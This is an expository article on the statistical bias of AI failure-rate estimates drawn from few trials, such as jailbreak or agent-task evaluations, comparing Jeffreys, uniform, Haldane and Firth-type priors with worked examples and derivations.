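# Jeffreys-Type Priors and the Bias of AI Failure Rates Estimated from Few Trials

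## What does it mean for an estimated failure rate to be biased?

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability, written p, that one trial of the system ends in failure. A trial is a single attempt with two possible outcomes, such as a jailbreak prompt that the model refuses or obeys, or an agent task that ends with or without a forbidden action. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they run n trials, count k failures, and estimate p from k and n. The estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the same evaluation differs from p. This bias comes from the formula that turns k and n into an estimate, so even a flawless evaluation can produce a heavily biased estimate.

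Many such formulas are Bayesian. They combine the trial results with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the trials. Analysts without earlier information often default to the Jeffreys prior, which the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (1946). The choice of prior usually matters little with thousands of trials, but with only twenty it can affect the estimate more than the data do.

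### Why the trials are few

One reason to run few trials is money. A single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for a model), according to *HiBayES* (2025), in which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute present statistical software built partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Trials also take time. The most expensive run in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) took more than 70 minutes and cost more than $33 for the agent's work alone, and the study did not repeat runs of the same configuration.

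The need for expert labour also keeps some benchmarks small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a dataset of 510 legal contracts, which law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of 2 million dollars, and FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark to which over 60 mathematicians contributed. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories contain fewer than three. Such specialised benchmarks often have tens to hundreds of items per task. One that the paper reanalyses, a test of tool use, has 20.

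### Twenty trials at a true rate of 1%

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing each trial, independently of the others, and testers run 20 trials. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, similarly model repeated attempts at one agent task as independent Bernoulli trials, each with two possible outcomes and the same fixed probability of success. The observed rate is used to estimate the true rate, which can't be observed directly. They count successes instead of failures, but the mathematics is the same.

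The obvious estimate is the raw proportion k/n, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed count most probable. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 20 trials is 0.99^20, or 0.818. So about 82 evaluations in 100 will give an estimate of 0%. Another 16 or 17 will have one failure and give 5%, one or two will have two failures and give 10%, and about one evaluation in a thousand will have three or more. None can give the true rate of 1%, because the possible estimates are five percentage points apart.

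The bias of an estimate is its average over repeated evaluations minus the true value. By this definition, the raw proportion of failures is unbiased. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average number of failures in 20 trials is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so the average estimate is 0.2/20, or 1%. The few evaluations that overestimate the rate by a factor of five or ten exactly offset the many with no failures. The same calculation works for any true failure rate p and any number of trials n.

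Unbiasedness is therefore a weaker property than it sounds. Kosmidis (2013) illustrates this in *Bias in parametric estimation*, a review of methods for reducing bias, with an estimator that uses only the first observation. Testers who did that here would report a failure rate of 100% in one of every hundred evaluations, on average, and 0% in the rest. The average estimate would again be 1%, so the bias would again be zero.

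The two procedures differ in variance, the average squared distance of an estimate from its own average. For the raw proportion, the variance is p(1 − p)/n, here 0.000495. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the failure rate. Using only the first trial gives a variance twenty times as large. Such scatter is easy to find in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), success rates from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run used.

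Mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimate from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. It can be low even when the estimate ignores the data. If the true failure rate is 1%, testers who always report 0% without running any trials have a bias of minus one percentage point, no variance, and a mean squared error of 0.0001, which is a fifth of the raw proportion's error with 20 trials. If the true rate were 30%, their mean squared error would be 0.09, compared with 0.0105 for the raw proportion.

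Testers also cannot compute the variance exactly, because it depends on the unknown p. They usually substitute k/n for p. After 0 failures in 20 trials, this gives an estimated variance of zero and an error bar of no width. Bowyer and colleagues show this defect on the 20-question benchmark, and it affects how often intervals contain the true failure rate.

### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian analyst multiplies the prior density at each value of p by the probability of the observed data at that value, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior distribution. Analysts usually summarize it with the posterior mean, the average of p under that distribution.

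For pass/fail data the arithmetic is short. A particular sequence with k failures and n − k passes has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a distribution over values between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior. The mean of Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b), which makes the posterior mean

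(a + k) / (a + b + n).

In this formula a acts like a number of imaginary failures and b like a number of imaginary passes, added to the real ones.

The oldest choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives every value of p the same weight. *Objective Priors* (Ghosh, 2011) traces it to Thomas Bayes in 1763 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1812. After 0 failures in 20 trials, its posterior mean is 1/22, or 4.5%.

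The posterior mean is also a weighted average of the raw proportion k/n and the prior mean a/(a + b), with weights n/(a + b + n) and (a + b)/(a + b + n). With the uniform prior and 20 trials, the prior mean is 50% and its weight is 2/22, so the estimate moves one-eleventh of the way from the raw proportion towards 50%. The raw proportion is unbiased, so all of the bias comes from this shift. If the true failure rate is 1%, the bias is one-eleventh of the distance from 1% to 50%, or about 4.5 percentage points.

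### Fisher information and the Jeffreys prior

The classic objection to the uniform prior is that it depends on the scale used to express the failure rate p. Statisticians often work with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as do logistic regression and the pass/fail models in *HiBayES*. A failure rate of 50% has log-odds 0, and a rate of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. If ignorance justifies equal weight for every p, it should also justify equal weight for every value of the log-odds. But the two conflict, as Duke University's lecture notes *The Jeffreys Prior* show. A uniform prior on p becomes a prior on the log-odds with height p(1 − p), which is about 25 times higher at a failure rate of 50% than at 1%. R. A. Fisher and other early twentieth-century statisticians saw this conflict as an objection to Bayesian inference as a whole.

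Jeffreys's remedy uses a quantity that carries Fisher's name. Fisher information measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to a small change in the parameter. For one trial, let x be 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The logarithm of the probability of x is x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is 1/p after a failure and −1/(1 − p) after a pass. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

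I(p) = p × 1/p² + (1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

At p = 50% this equals 4, and at p = 1% it is about 101. It is larger at 1% because a move from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of failures, while a move from 50% to 51% barely changes it. Information adds up across independent trials, so 20 trials at 1% hold about 2,020 units. The reciprocal of 2,020 is 0.000495, which is the variance of the raw proportion. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, which Kosmidis reviews, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below that reciprocal, so the raw proportion is as precise as an unbiased estimate can be.

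The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a failure rate p, this is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Using this prior is like adding half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary pass to the observed results. Its density is highest near 0 and 1, and it puts 6.4% of its probability on failure rates below 1%, compared with 1% for the uniform prior.

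The square root solves the scale problem because the rule gives the same prior whether it is applied to p or to the log-odds. A small step in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Information changes by the square of that factor, so on the log-odds scale it is p(1 − p), and the rule gives the prior √(p(1 − p)). Converting the prior already found for p to the log-odds means multiplying it by p(1 − p), which also gives √(p(1 − p)). Two analysts who apply the rule on different scales therefore get the same posterior and agree on the probability of any statement such as "the failure rate is below 2%".

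Jeffreys did not propose his prior to reduce bias. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008), a guide to the book in which Jeffreys later developed the idea, finds no motivation for the prior in that book beyond invariance and consistency. Jeffreys even wavered over which prior to use for probabilities, conceding at one point that one might as well use the uniform prior but later calling the uniform prior rather unsatisfactory.

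The table applies the three estimates to the running example.

| Failures in 20 trials | Chance at a true rate of 1% | Raw proportion | Posterior mean, uniform prior | Posterior mean, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 0% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 5% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 10% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 15% or more | 18.2% or more | 16.7% or more |
| Average over all evaluations | | 1% | 5.5% | 3.3% |

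With the Jeffreys prior, the average estimate is more than three times the true rate. Jeffreys thought that an ordinary change of prior was "comparable with the effect of one extra observation", in a passage that Robert and colleagues quote. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior does add exactly one imaginary trial, counted as half a failure and half a success. This raises the estimate so much because the 20 real trials contain only 0.2 failures on average, while the imaginary one adds 0.5.

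### The posterior mean depends on the scale

The Jeffreys prior gives the same posterior on every scale, but the posterior mean depends on the scale used. For example, the most common result, 0 failures in 20 trials, gives a Beta(0.5, 20.5) posterior. The mean of p is 2.4%, well above the true rate of 1%. The mean of the log-odds under the same posterior is −4.96, which converts to a failure rate of 0.7%, below the true rate.

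The gap arises because the log-odds scale stretches out small rates. The step from 0.1% to 0.01% is about as long on that scale as the step from 1% to 0.1%, so the smallest rates lower the mean log-odds a lot but hardly affect the mean of p. In general, the mean of a transformed quantity differs from the transform of its mean unless the transformation is a straight line. The posterior median is about 1.1% whichever scale is used to compute it, because changing the scale keeps values in the same order.

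Bias also depends on the scale, so a claim that a prior removes bias is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. In the textbook case Kosmidis gives, the usual estimate of a variance is unbiased, but its square root is a biased estimate of the standard deviation. In the running example, the raw proportion is unbiased for p, but the corresponding estimate of the log-odds has no finite average because the log-odds of 0% is minus infinity.

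### What "first-order" means

For many common estimators, Kosmidis explains, one can write the bias as a series in the number of trials:

bias = c/n + d/n² + further terms,

where c and d may depend on p but not on n. Doubling the number of trials halves the c/n part and quarters the d/n² part, so for large n the c/n part dominates. That part is the first-order bias, or the bias "of order 1/n".

For example, the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior has an average of (np + 1/2)/(n + 1), so its bias is (1/2 − p)/(n + 1). Since 1/(n + 1) equals 1/n − 1/n² plus smaller terms, c is 1/2 − p and d is p − 1/2. In the running example, c/n is 2.45 percentage points and d/n² is −0.12, while the exact bias is 2.33. Removing the c/n term alone would remove nearly all of the bias.

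Statisticians with large samples seldom worry about bias. The standard deviation of an estimate shrinks only like 1/√n, more slowly than the bias, so with enough data the bias is small compared with the random scatter. With 2,000 trials of the same system, the Jeffreys posterior mean would have a bias of 0.02 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.22. With 20 trials, the bias is 2.3 points and the standard deviation is 2.1.

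The series describes what happens as n grows while p stays fixed, so it is not guaranteed to be accurate for 20 trials at a failure rate of 1%, where fewer than one evaluation in five produces any failures. An estimate with c = 0 has no first-order bias, which is a weaker property than being exactly unbiased, as k/n is.

Under the Jeffreys prior, c is zero only when the true failure rate is 50%. In *Priors for Reducing Asymptotic Bias of the Posterior Mean*, Miyata and Yanagimoto (2024) looked for a prior that makes c zero at every value of the parameter. For models with a single parameter, they found that this prior is the Fisher information, which is the square of the Jeffreys prior.

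## Which prior removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean?

In a model with one unknown parameter, the ordinary Jeffreys prior removes half of the first-order bias that a flat prior would leave, and its square removes all of it. Both results follow from a formula that splits the bias of the posterior mean into two parts. The first is the bias of the maximum likelihood estimate, which does not depend on the prior. The second is the gap between that estimate and the posterior mean, which an analyst can adjust by choosing a prior that makes the two parts cancel.

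Miyata and Yanagimoto carry out the calculation for any number of parameters. With one parameter, it takes little more than a Taylor series. Let θ be the parameter and ℓ(θ) the log-probability of all the outcomes in n independent, identically distributed trials, with primes for derivatives in θ. At the true θ, the first derivative of a single trial's log-probability averages zero and the second averages −I, where I is the Fisher information in one trial. The calculation also uses two other single-trial averages, T for the third derivative and C for the product of the first and second derivatives.

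### The bias of the maximum likelihood estimate

The maximum likelihood estimate, written θ̂, sits at the peak of ℓ, where the slope is zero. Expanding that slope around the true θ gives

0 = ℓ'(θ) + (θ̂ − θ) ℓ''(θ) + ½ (θ̂ − θ)² ℓ'''(θ) + smaller terms.

Now average every term over repeated evaluations. The first term averages zero. In the second term, ℓ'' averages −nI, which contributes −nI times the bias of θ̂. But ℓ'' also varies from one evaluation to the next, and it varies together with θ̂. Since θ̂ − θ is roughly ℓ'(θ)/(nI), this joint variation adds C/I. In the third term, (θ̂ − θ)² averages about 1/(nI) and ℓ''' about nT, so the contribution is T/(2I). Setting the sum to zero and solving for the bias gives

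bias of θ̂ = (T + 2C) / (2nI²) + smaller terms.

Miyata and Yanagimoto take the general version of this formula from a 1968 paper by D. R. Cox and E. J. Snell. T measures how lopsided the likelihood is around its peak. C measures whether samples that raise the estimate also tend to flatten the peak.

### The gap between the posterior mean and the maximum likelihood estimate

The posterior density is proportional to π(θ) times e to the power ℓ(θ), where π is the prior. Let u = θ − θ̂ be the distance from the peak of the likelihood. Close to the peak,

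log posterior = constant + u (log π)' − ½ nI u² + (nT/6) u³ + smaller terms.

The u² term alone would give a bell curve centred on θ̂ with variance 1/(nI), so the posterior mean would equal θ̂. The other two terms move the mean. The prior term tilts the curve towards values with higher prior density, and the cubic term makes one tail longer than the other.

The Laplace approximation treats both terms as small corrections, so it multiplies the bell curve by 1 + u (log π)' + (nT/6) u³. The mean of u under the corrected curve is the bell-curve average of u² (log π)' + (nT/6) u⁴. For a bell curve with variance 1/(nI), u² averages 1/(nI) and u⁴ averages 3/(nI)². Therefore

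posterior mean − θ̂ = (1/(nI)) × [(log π)' + T/(2I)] + smaller terms.

A flat prior has (log π)' = 0, but the T term remains because the mean of a lopsided curve lies on the side of its longer tail.

### Adding the two parts

The sum of the two results is

bias of the posterior mean = (1/(nI)) × [(log π)' + (T + C)/I] + smaller terms.

T + C turns out to be a familiar quantity. A small change in θ alters the average second derivative, −I, in two ways: it changes the second derivative itself, which contributes T, and it changes how often each outcome occurs, which contributes C. So T + C is the derivative of −I, and the formula becomes

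bias of the posterior mean = (1/(nI)) × d/dθ log(π/I) + o(1/n),

where o(1/n) stands for terms that shrink faster than 1/n. The first-order bias is zero at every θ only if π/I is constant, so π has to be proportional to I. The result holds under regularity conditions that become important when failures are rare.

The formula also shows how far other priors fall short. A flat prior leaves a first-order bias of −I'/(nI²). For the Jeffreys prior, log π is half of log I, so the prior supplies half of the slope required and leaves half of that bias:

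−I' / (2nI²).

The Jeffreys prior removes the first-order bias only if the Fisher information is constant, as it is for the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. In that case the Jeffreys prior, its square and the flat prior are all the same.

### The check on pass/fail trials

For a failure rate p, the information is I = 1/(p(1 − p)), and its derivative is −(1 − 2p) I². Substituting these into the formula gives a first-order bias of (1 − 2p)/(2n) under the Jeffreys prior. This agrees with the exact calculation for the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, where the coefficient of 1/n was 1/2 − p. The uniform prior gives twice as much first-order bias, (1 − 2p)/n.

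Both priors pull the estimate towards 50%. *Progression to the mean* (2026), a comparison of Bayesian clinical prediction models, describes the same pull in logistic regression. According to the paper, the Jeffreys prior should predict the total number of events less accurately than a flat prior on the coefficients, but give less extreme predictions.

On the scale of p, T is 2/p² − 2/(1 − p)² and C is −T/2, so T + 2C is zero, as it must be because the raw proportion is unbiased. A prior can therefore remove the bias only if it makes the posterior mean equal the raw proportion.

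The squared Jeffreys prior removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean. For pass/fail trials with failure rate p, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), the Haldane prior or Beta(0, 0), which adds no imaginary failures or passes. After k failures in n trials, the posterior is Beta(k, n − k), and its mean is the raw proportion of failures, k/n.

An obvious defect of the Haldane prior is that the posterior has no mean after 0 failures. The prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, and with 0 failures the posterior is improper too. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 82% of 20-trial evaluations would have 0 failures.

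### Each quantity needs its own prior

The calculation can start from the log-odds instead of p, in which case the information is p(1 − p). The squared Jeffreys prior then gives the log-odds a density proportional to p(1 − p), which is equivalent to a uniform prior on p. The uniform prior, which had the largest bias for p, therefore removes the first-order bias for the log-odds. Miyata and Yanagimoto point out the same relation in the exponential families, a wider class of models.

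The table gives the first-order bias of the posterior mean on both scales, along with its size for 100 trials at a true failure rate of 10% (log-odds of −2.20).

| Prior on p | Bias for p | Bias for the log-odds | Size for p | Size for the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane, Beta(0, 0) | 0 | −(1 − 2p)/(np(1 − p)) | 0 | −0.089 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | (1 − 2p)/(2n) | −(1 − 2p)/(2np(1 − p)) | 0.4 points | −0.044 |
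| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | (1 − 2p)/n | 0 | 0.8 points | 0 |

The Jeffreys prior is in the middle on both scales, a drawback that comes with its invariance. The squared rule is not invariant. Suppose two analysts apply it on different scales, and both see 1 failure in 20 trials. The analyst who wants an unbiased p uses the Haldane prior and reports 5%. The analyst who wants unbiased log-odds uses the uniform prior and gets a posterior mean of −2.55, which converts to 7.3%. Neither analyst is wrong, because they are estimating different quantities.

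The difference is easy to overlook when using logistic regression software. Logistic regression works with log-odds, so the squared Jeffreys prior for its coefficients removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean of the log-odds, not of the failure rate p. With a single group of trials and no predictors, that prior is uniform in p, and the posterior mean of p has twice the first-order bias it would have under the ordinary Jeffreys prior.

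A general rule covers every smooth, steadily rising or falling function g(p). To remove the first-order bias of the posterior mean of g(p), the prior on p must be proportional to

I(p) / |g'(p)|.

For the log-odds, g' is 1/(p(1− p)), which cancels the information and leaves the uniform prior.

Another example is the average number of attempts until the first failure, 1/p. Here the rule gives a prior proportional to p/(1 − p), which adds two imaginary failures. After k failures in n trials, the posterior mean of 1/p is (n + 1)/(k + 1). Its average over repeated evaluations is (1/p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(n+1)), so its bias shrinks exponentially as n grows, much faster than 1/n. If the true failure rate is 1%, the true value of 1/p is 100, and the estimate averages 99.3 with 500 trials. With 20 trials, the expected number of failures is only 0.2 and the estimate averages 19, so the asymptotic rule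 can still leave a large bias in small samples.

One can also fix the prior and look for a quantity whose estimate then has no first-order bias. *A Bayesian Construction of Asymptotically Unbiased Estimators* (Hirose and Mano, 2020) studies both this problem and the choice of prior for a given quantity, using estimates based on the posterior mode, the value at which the posterior density peaks. For the posterior mean, the rule above matches the Jeffreys prior to the function whose slope is the square root of the information. For pass/fail trials, that function is the arcsine of √p, up to a constant factor. The information is constant on this scale, so the Jeffreys prior is flat and its posterior mean has no first-order bias. However, evaluators seldom have a reason to report a failure rate on this scale.

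### Hartigan's theorem

These results are much older than Miyata and Yanagimoto's paper. Hartigan (1965), in *The Asymptotically Unbiased Prior Distribution*, allowed the analyst to choose any smooth loss function L(θ, φ), the penalty for reporting φ when the truth is θ. He showed that the prior that minimizes the asymptotic bias is

π(θ) ∝ I(θ) / √(∂²L/∂φ²), with the second derivative taken at φ = θ.

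An estimate is unbiased in Hartigan's broader sense if its average loss is no greater when measured against the true value than against any other value. With squared error as the loss, this is the ordinary definition, because the value with the smallest average squared distance from an estimate is the estimate's average.

For squared error in θ, the second derivative of the loss is constant, and the theorem gives the Fisher information as the prior. For squared error in g(θ), the second derivative is proportional to g'(θ)², which gives the rule for changing scale. Choosing a scale is therefore one way of choosing a loss function.

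The theorem also shows that the Jeffreys prior removes the first-order bias of the estimated log-odds in pass/fail trials. The relevant loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice that measures how poorly the reported distribution of outcomes fits data from the true one. Its second derivative is the Fisher information I, so the formula gives I/√I, the Jeffreys prior. The best estimate under this loss is again the posterior mean of p, (k + 1/2)/(n + 1). Its log-odds, log((k + 1/2)/(n − k + 1/2)), estimate the true log-odds without first-order bias, although the posterior mean still has a first-order bias as an estimate of p.

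This is consistent with the table, which covers the posterior mean of the log-odds, not the log-odds of the posterior mean. A claim that the Jeffreys prior "removes bias" can therefore be true or false, depending on whether the analyst converts to log-odds before or after taking the posterior mean.

Miyata and Yanagimoto wrote that they knew of little earlier research on priors that remove the first-order bias of the posterior mean, and they did not cite Hartigan. Their result for one parameter and squared error is the same as Hartigan's. They also give explicit conditions for models with several parameters and link these priors to two other families.

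### Exact unbiasedness

Removing the 1/n term of the bias still leaves smaller terms. In *Single Observation Unbiased Priors*, Meng and Zaslavsky (2002) asked when a prior removes them all, making the posterior mean exactly unbiased even with a single observation. That observation can be a summary of many trials, such as the number of failures k.

The motivation came from the US census. Census takers miss some households, so statisticians estimate the true number in each of many thousands of small blocks. Most users care about totals over many blocks, where a small bias in the same direction in every block adds up.

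AI benchmarks with many small categories have the same problem. Suppose a benchmark has 50 categories of 20 trials each, with a true failure rate of 1% in every category. Averaging the 50 Jeffreys posterior means cuts the standard deviation from 2.1 percentage points to 0.3, but the bias remains at 2.3 points.

For the failure rate p, the prior that makes the posterior mean exactly unbiased is again 1/(p(1 − p)), the Haldane prior. Meng and Zaslavsky credit Hartigan with the underlying result. The Haldane prior is flat on the log-odds scale, so the posterior on that scale is proportional to the likelihood. The derivative of the likelihood with respect to the log-odds is (k − np) times the likelihood. The integral of this derivative over all log-odds is the difference between the likelihood's values at the two ends, and both values are zero if there is at least one failure and one pass. So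 k − np averages zero under the posterior, and the posterior mean of p is exactly k/n.

With 0 failures the argument does not hold, because the likelihood approaches 1 instead of 0 as the log-odds fall towards minus infinity. For this case, Meng and Zaslavsky by convention assign all of the posterior probability to p = 0. This keeps the estimate unbiased but treats it as certain that the system never fails. Hartigan (1998), in *The Maximum Likelihood Prior*, accepts that the posterior is improper here and notes that such samples have negligible probability as n grows.

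A prior that makes the posterior mean exactly unbiased almost has to be improper. If a proper prior gave an unbiased posterior mean d, we could draw θ from the prior and then draw data given θ. Over these draws, the average of θd would equal the average of d², because d is the mean of θ given the data. It would also equal the average of θ², because d is unbiased. The average of (θ − d)² would then be zero, so the estimate would have to be exactly right every time, which is impossible with 20 pass/fail trials. The uniform and Jeffreys priors on p are both proper, so neither can give an exactly unbiased estimate of p.

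The exact result extends to some other quantities. For p², the chance that two independent trials both fail, Meng and Zaslavsky's prior is 1/(p²(1 − p)), and the posterior mean, k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)), is exactly unbiased. But after a single failure in 20 trials this posterior is improper too, and the convention again puts all of the probability on p = 0, even though a system with p = 0 cannot fail. This prior is clearly a device for producing an unbiased estimate, and no one could hold it as a belief about the system.

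For other quantities, no prior makes the posterior mean exactly unbiased. The log-odds are an example, because the average of any estimate that depends only on k is a polynomial in p, and no polynomial goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero. Meng and Zaslavsky give a more troubling example, the cube of the mean of a normal distribution with known variance. Hartigan's formula produces a prior for it, but that prior puts so much weight near zero that the posterior is improper for every sample size. The first-order formula does not apply there because the posterior mean does not exist.

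### Several parameters

Many evaluations estimate several parameters at once, such as the failure rates of two systems or the coefficients of a regression. The Fisher information is then a matrix, with an entry I_js for each pair of parameters. Let I^rs be the entries of its inverse. The first-order bias of every parameter's posterior mean disappears if the prior satisfies

∂ log π/∂θ_j = Σ I^rs × ∂I_js/∂θ_r for every parameter θ_j,

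where the sum runs over all r and s. Miyata and Yanagimoto derive this system from the same two parts as before. With one parameter it reduces to (log π)' = I'/I, and the solution is π ∝ I.

For several parameters, the square of the Jeffreys prior is the determinant of the information matrix. The slope of its logarithm is Σ I^rs × ∂I_rs/∂θ_j, which differs from the required slope only in that the indices j and r are exchanged. The squared prior therefore removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean if the exchange makes no difference, which is always true when there is only one parameter.

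Miyata and Yanagimoto give a condition that guarantees this: every first derivative of the log-likelihood must be uncorrelated with every second derivative. The condition holds in logistic regression because the second derivatives do not depend on which trials fail. More generally, it holds in exponential families on their canonical scale, which for pass/fail trials is the log-odds.

Outside such cases, squaring the Jeffreys prior can make the bias worse. For measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, Miyata and Yanagimoto find that the correct prior is 1/variance², which makes the posterior mean of the variance equal to the usual unbiased estimate. The squared Jeffreys prior, which is the determinant of the information matrix, is proportional to 1/variance³. With 20 measurements, the posterior mean overestimates the variance by 5.6% on average under the ordinary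 Jeffreys prior and underestimates it by 9.5% under the squared one.

The same thing can happen with pass/fail data. Suppose an attack gets past an input filter with probability q, and an attack that gets past it draws a harmful answer with probability r. The system of equations gives a separate Haldane prior on each probability, but the determinant is 1/((1 − q) r(1 − r)), which lacks the factor 1/q. The factor cancels because a higher q lets more attacks through, which provides more information about r. With the determinant as the prior, the posterior mean of q is (k + 1)/(n + 1) when k of n attacks get past the filter. If q is 1% and n is 20, its bias is 4.7 percentage points, slightly more than the uniform prior's bias for a single failure rate.

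### When no prior works

With several parameters, the system may have no solution at all. It prescribes the slope of log π in every direction at every point, and not every set of slopes belongs to a surface. If the slopes on a map are inconsistent, a walker could follow them around a loop and return to the starting point at a different height. For a smooth function, the order of differentiation does not matter. So if v_j is the slope that the system prescribes in direction j, a solution requires

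∂v_j/∂θ_k = ∂v_k/∂θ_j for every pair j and k.

This is the integrability condition. If it holds throughout a parameter region without holes, a solution exists.

Hartigan's 1965 paper also covered several parameters, but Hirose and Mano point out that his argument assumed that a solution exists. In 1998 Hartigan proposed a related prior that makes the Bayesian estimate nearly equal to the maximum likelihood estimate. This prior has to pass the same kind of test, and his example of a model that fails is a mixture of two normal distributions with the mixing probability and one variance unknown. Miyata and Yanagimoto do not establish when their own system has a solution in general.

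A comparison of two AI systems is enough to produce a failure. Let their failure rates be p₁ and p₂, with n trials of each, and suppose the testers want unbiased estimates of p₁ and of the ratio p₂/p₁. To remove the first-order bias of p₁, the slope of log π in the direction of p₁ must equal the slope of log I(p₁), which does not involve p₂. To remove the bias of the ratio as well, the slope in the direction of p₂ must equal the slope of log I(p₂) minus

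2(1 − p₁) / (p₁(1 − p₂)),

which does involve p₁. Differentiating the first slope by p₂ gives zero, while differentiating the second by p₁ gives 2/(p₁²(1 − p₂)). The two are never equal, so no prior removes both biases.

The testers can still get either estimate separately. A prior of p₁/(1 − p₁) for the first system and a Haldane prior for the second remove the first-order bias of the ratio. But with 20 trials and a true p₁ of 1%, the mean of the first system's posterior would overestimate p₁ by nine percentage points on average. Separate Haldane priors remove the first-order bias of both rates and therefore of their difference, p₂ − p₁, so estimating the difference does not create this conflict.

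## How do Firth's correction and moment-matching priors differ from it?

Firth's correction and moment-matching priors are better known than the prior that removes the first-order bias of the posterior mean, which they resemble but differ from in aim. David Firth, in *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates* (1993), removed the first-order bias of the maximum likelihood estimate. In many models his corrected estimate is a posterior mode, the peak of the posterior density. Malay Ghosh and R. Liu introduced moment-matching priors in 2011. These make the posterior mean agree with the maximum likelihood estimate, even if that estimate is biased. Testers who confuse these aims will choose the wrong prior. When they estimate log-odds, for example, the ordinary Jeffreys prior removes the first-order bias of the posterior mode but not of the posterior mean.

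### Firth's change to the score equation

One way to correct an estimate is to estimate its bias and subtract it, as the jackknife and the bootstrap do, both of which Kosmidis reviews. This requires a finite initial estimate, and *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) recounts Firth's point that a finite estimate is not guaranteed. After 0 failures in 20 trials, for example, the maximum likelihood estimate of the log-odds is minus infinity, so subtraction cannot correct it.

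Firth changed the equation instead of its solution. Statisticians call the slope of the log-likelihood, ℓ'(θ), the score, and the maximum likelihood estimate makes it zero. Near the solution, the score falls by about nI for every unit increase in θ, so subtracting nI × b from the score lowers the solution by about b. Let b be the first-order bias of the maximum likelihood estimate, (T + 2C)/(2nI²), where T is again the average third derivative of one trial's log-probability and C the average product of its first two derivatives. The equation becomes

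ℓ'(θ) − (T + 2C)/(2I) = 0,

and its solution has no first-order bias. The correction depends on θ itself, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not have to exist.

The same equation describes a posterior mode. The log posterior is ℓ(θ) + log π(θ) plus a constant, so its peak lies where ℓ' + (log π)' = 0. Firth's estimate is therefore the posterior mode under a prior with

(log π)' = −(T + 2C)/(2I).

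On the natural scale of an exponential family, where the data multiply the parameter in the log-likelihood, the prior that satisfies Firth's condition is the Jeffreys prior. For pass/fail trials the natural scale is the log-odds λ, because ℓ = kλ − n log(1 + e^λ). The second derivative of ℓ does not contain k, so it is the same in every evaluation and cannot vary together with the first derivative. Therefore C = 0. Since T + C = −I', this gives T = −I', and Firth's condition becomes (log π)' = I'/(2I), which is the slope of log √I. *Mean and median bias reduction* (2021) gives the corresponding argument for several parameters.

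For pass/fail trials the score is k − np. The information on the log-odds scale is p(1 − p), and I'/(2I) works out to 1/2 − p. Firth's equation is then

k − np + 1/2 − p = 0,

so p = (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), and the estimated log-odds are

log((k + 1/2)/(n − k + 1/2)).

Hartigan's theorem gave this same estimate by a different route, as the log-odds of the Jeffreys posterior mean of p. The estimate is finite even with 0 failures, though its behaviour when failures are rare needs separate treatment. After 1 failure in 20 trials it is −2.56, compared with −2.94 for maximum likelihood.

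In logistic regression with predictors, Firth's method similarly amounts to adding h/2 successes and h trials to each group of observations, according to *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement*. Here h is the group's leverage, a measure of how much its own result determines its fitted value. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. If testers try five types of attack and give each its own coefficient, every h is 1, and the method adds one imaginary trial per type, counted as half failure and half pass.

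When a model has fewer coefficients than groups, the leverages depend on the fitted probabilities, so software has to alternate between fitting the model and adjusting the counts. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) develops such a procedure and proves that the Jeffreys penalty gives finite estimates in logistic regression and several related models. *A modified score function for monotone likelihood in promotion time cure rate* (2026) applies the method to survival models in which some patients are cured.

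### When Firth's prior is not the Jeffreys prior

On the scale of p, the raw proportion k/n is unbiased, so T + 2C = 0 and Firth's correction is zero. His prior is therefore uniform. Under this prior, the posterior mode is k/n and so is unbiased, but the posterior mean is biased.

The Jeffreys prior is the wrong choice when the failure rate p is estimated by the mode of its posterior density. After 1 failure in 20 trials, that density peaks at 2.6%, below the raw proportion of 5%. Under the same posterior, the density for the log-odds peaks at a value that converts to 7.1%. The peak moves because changing the scale stretches some regions and compresses others, which changes the height of the density.

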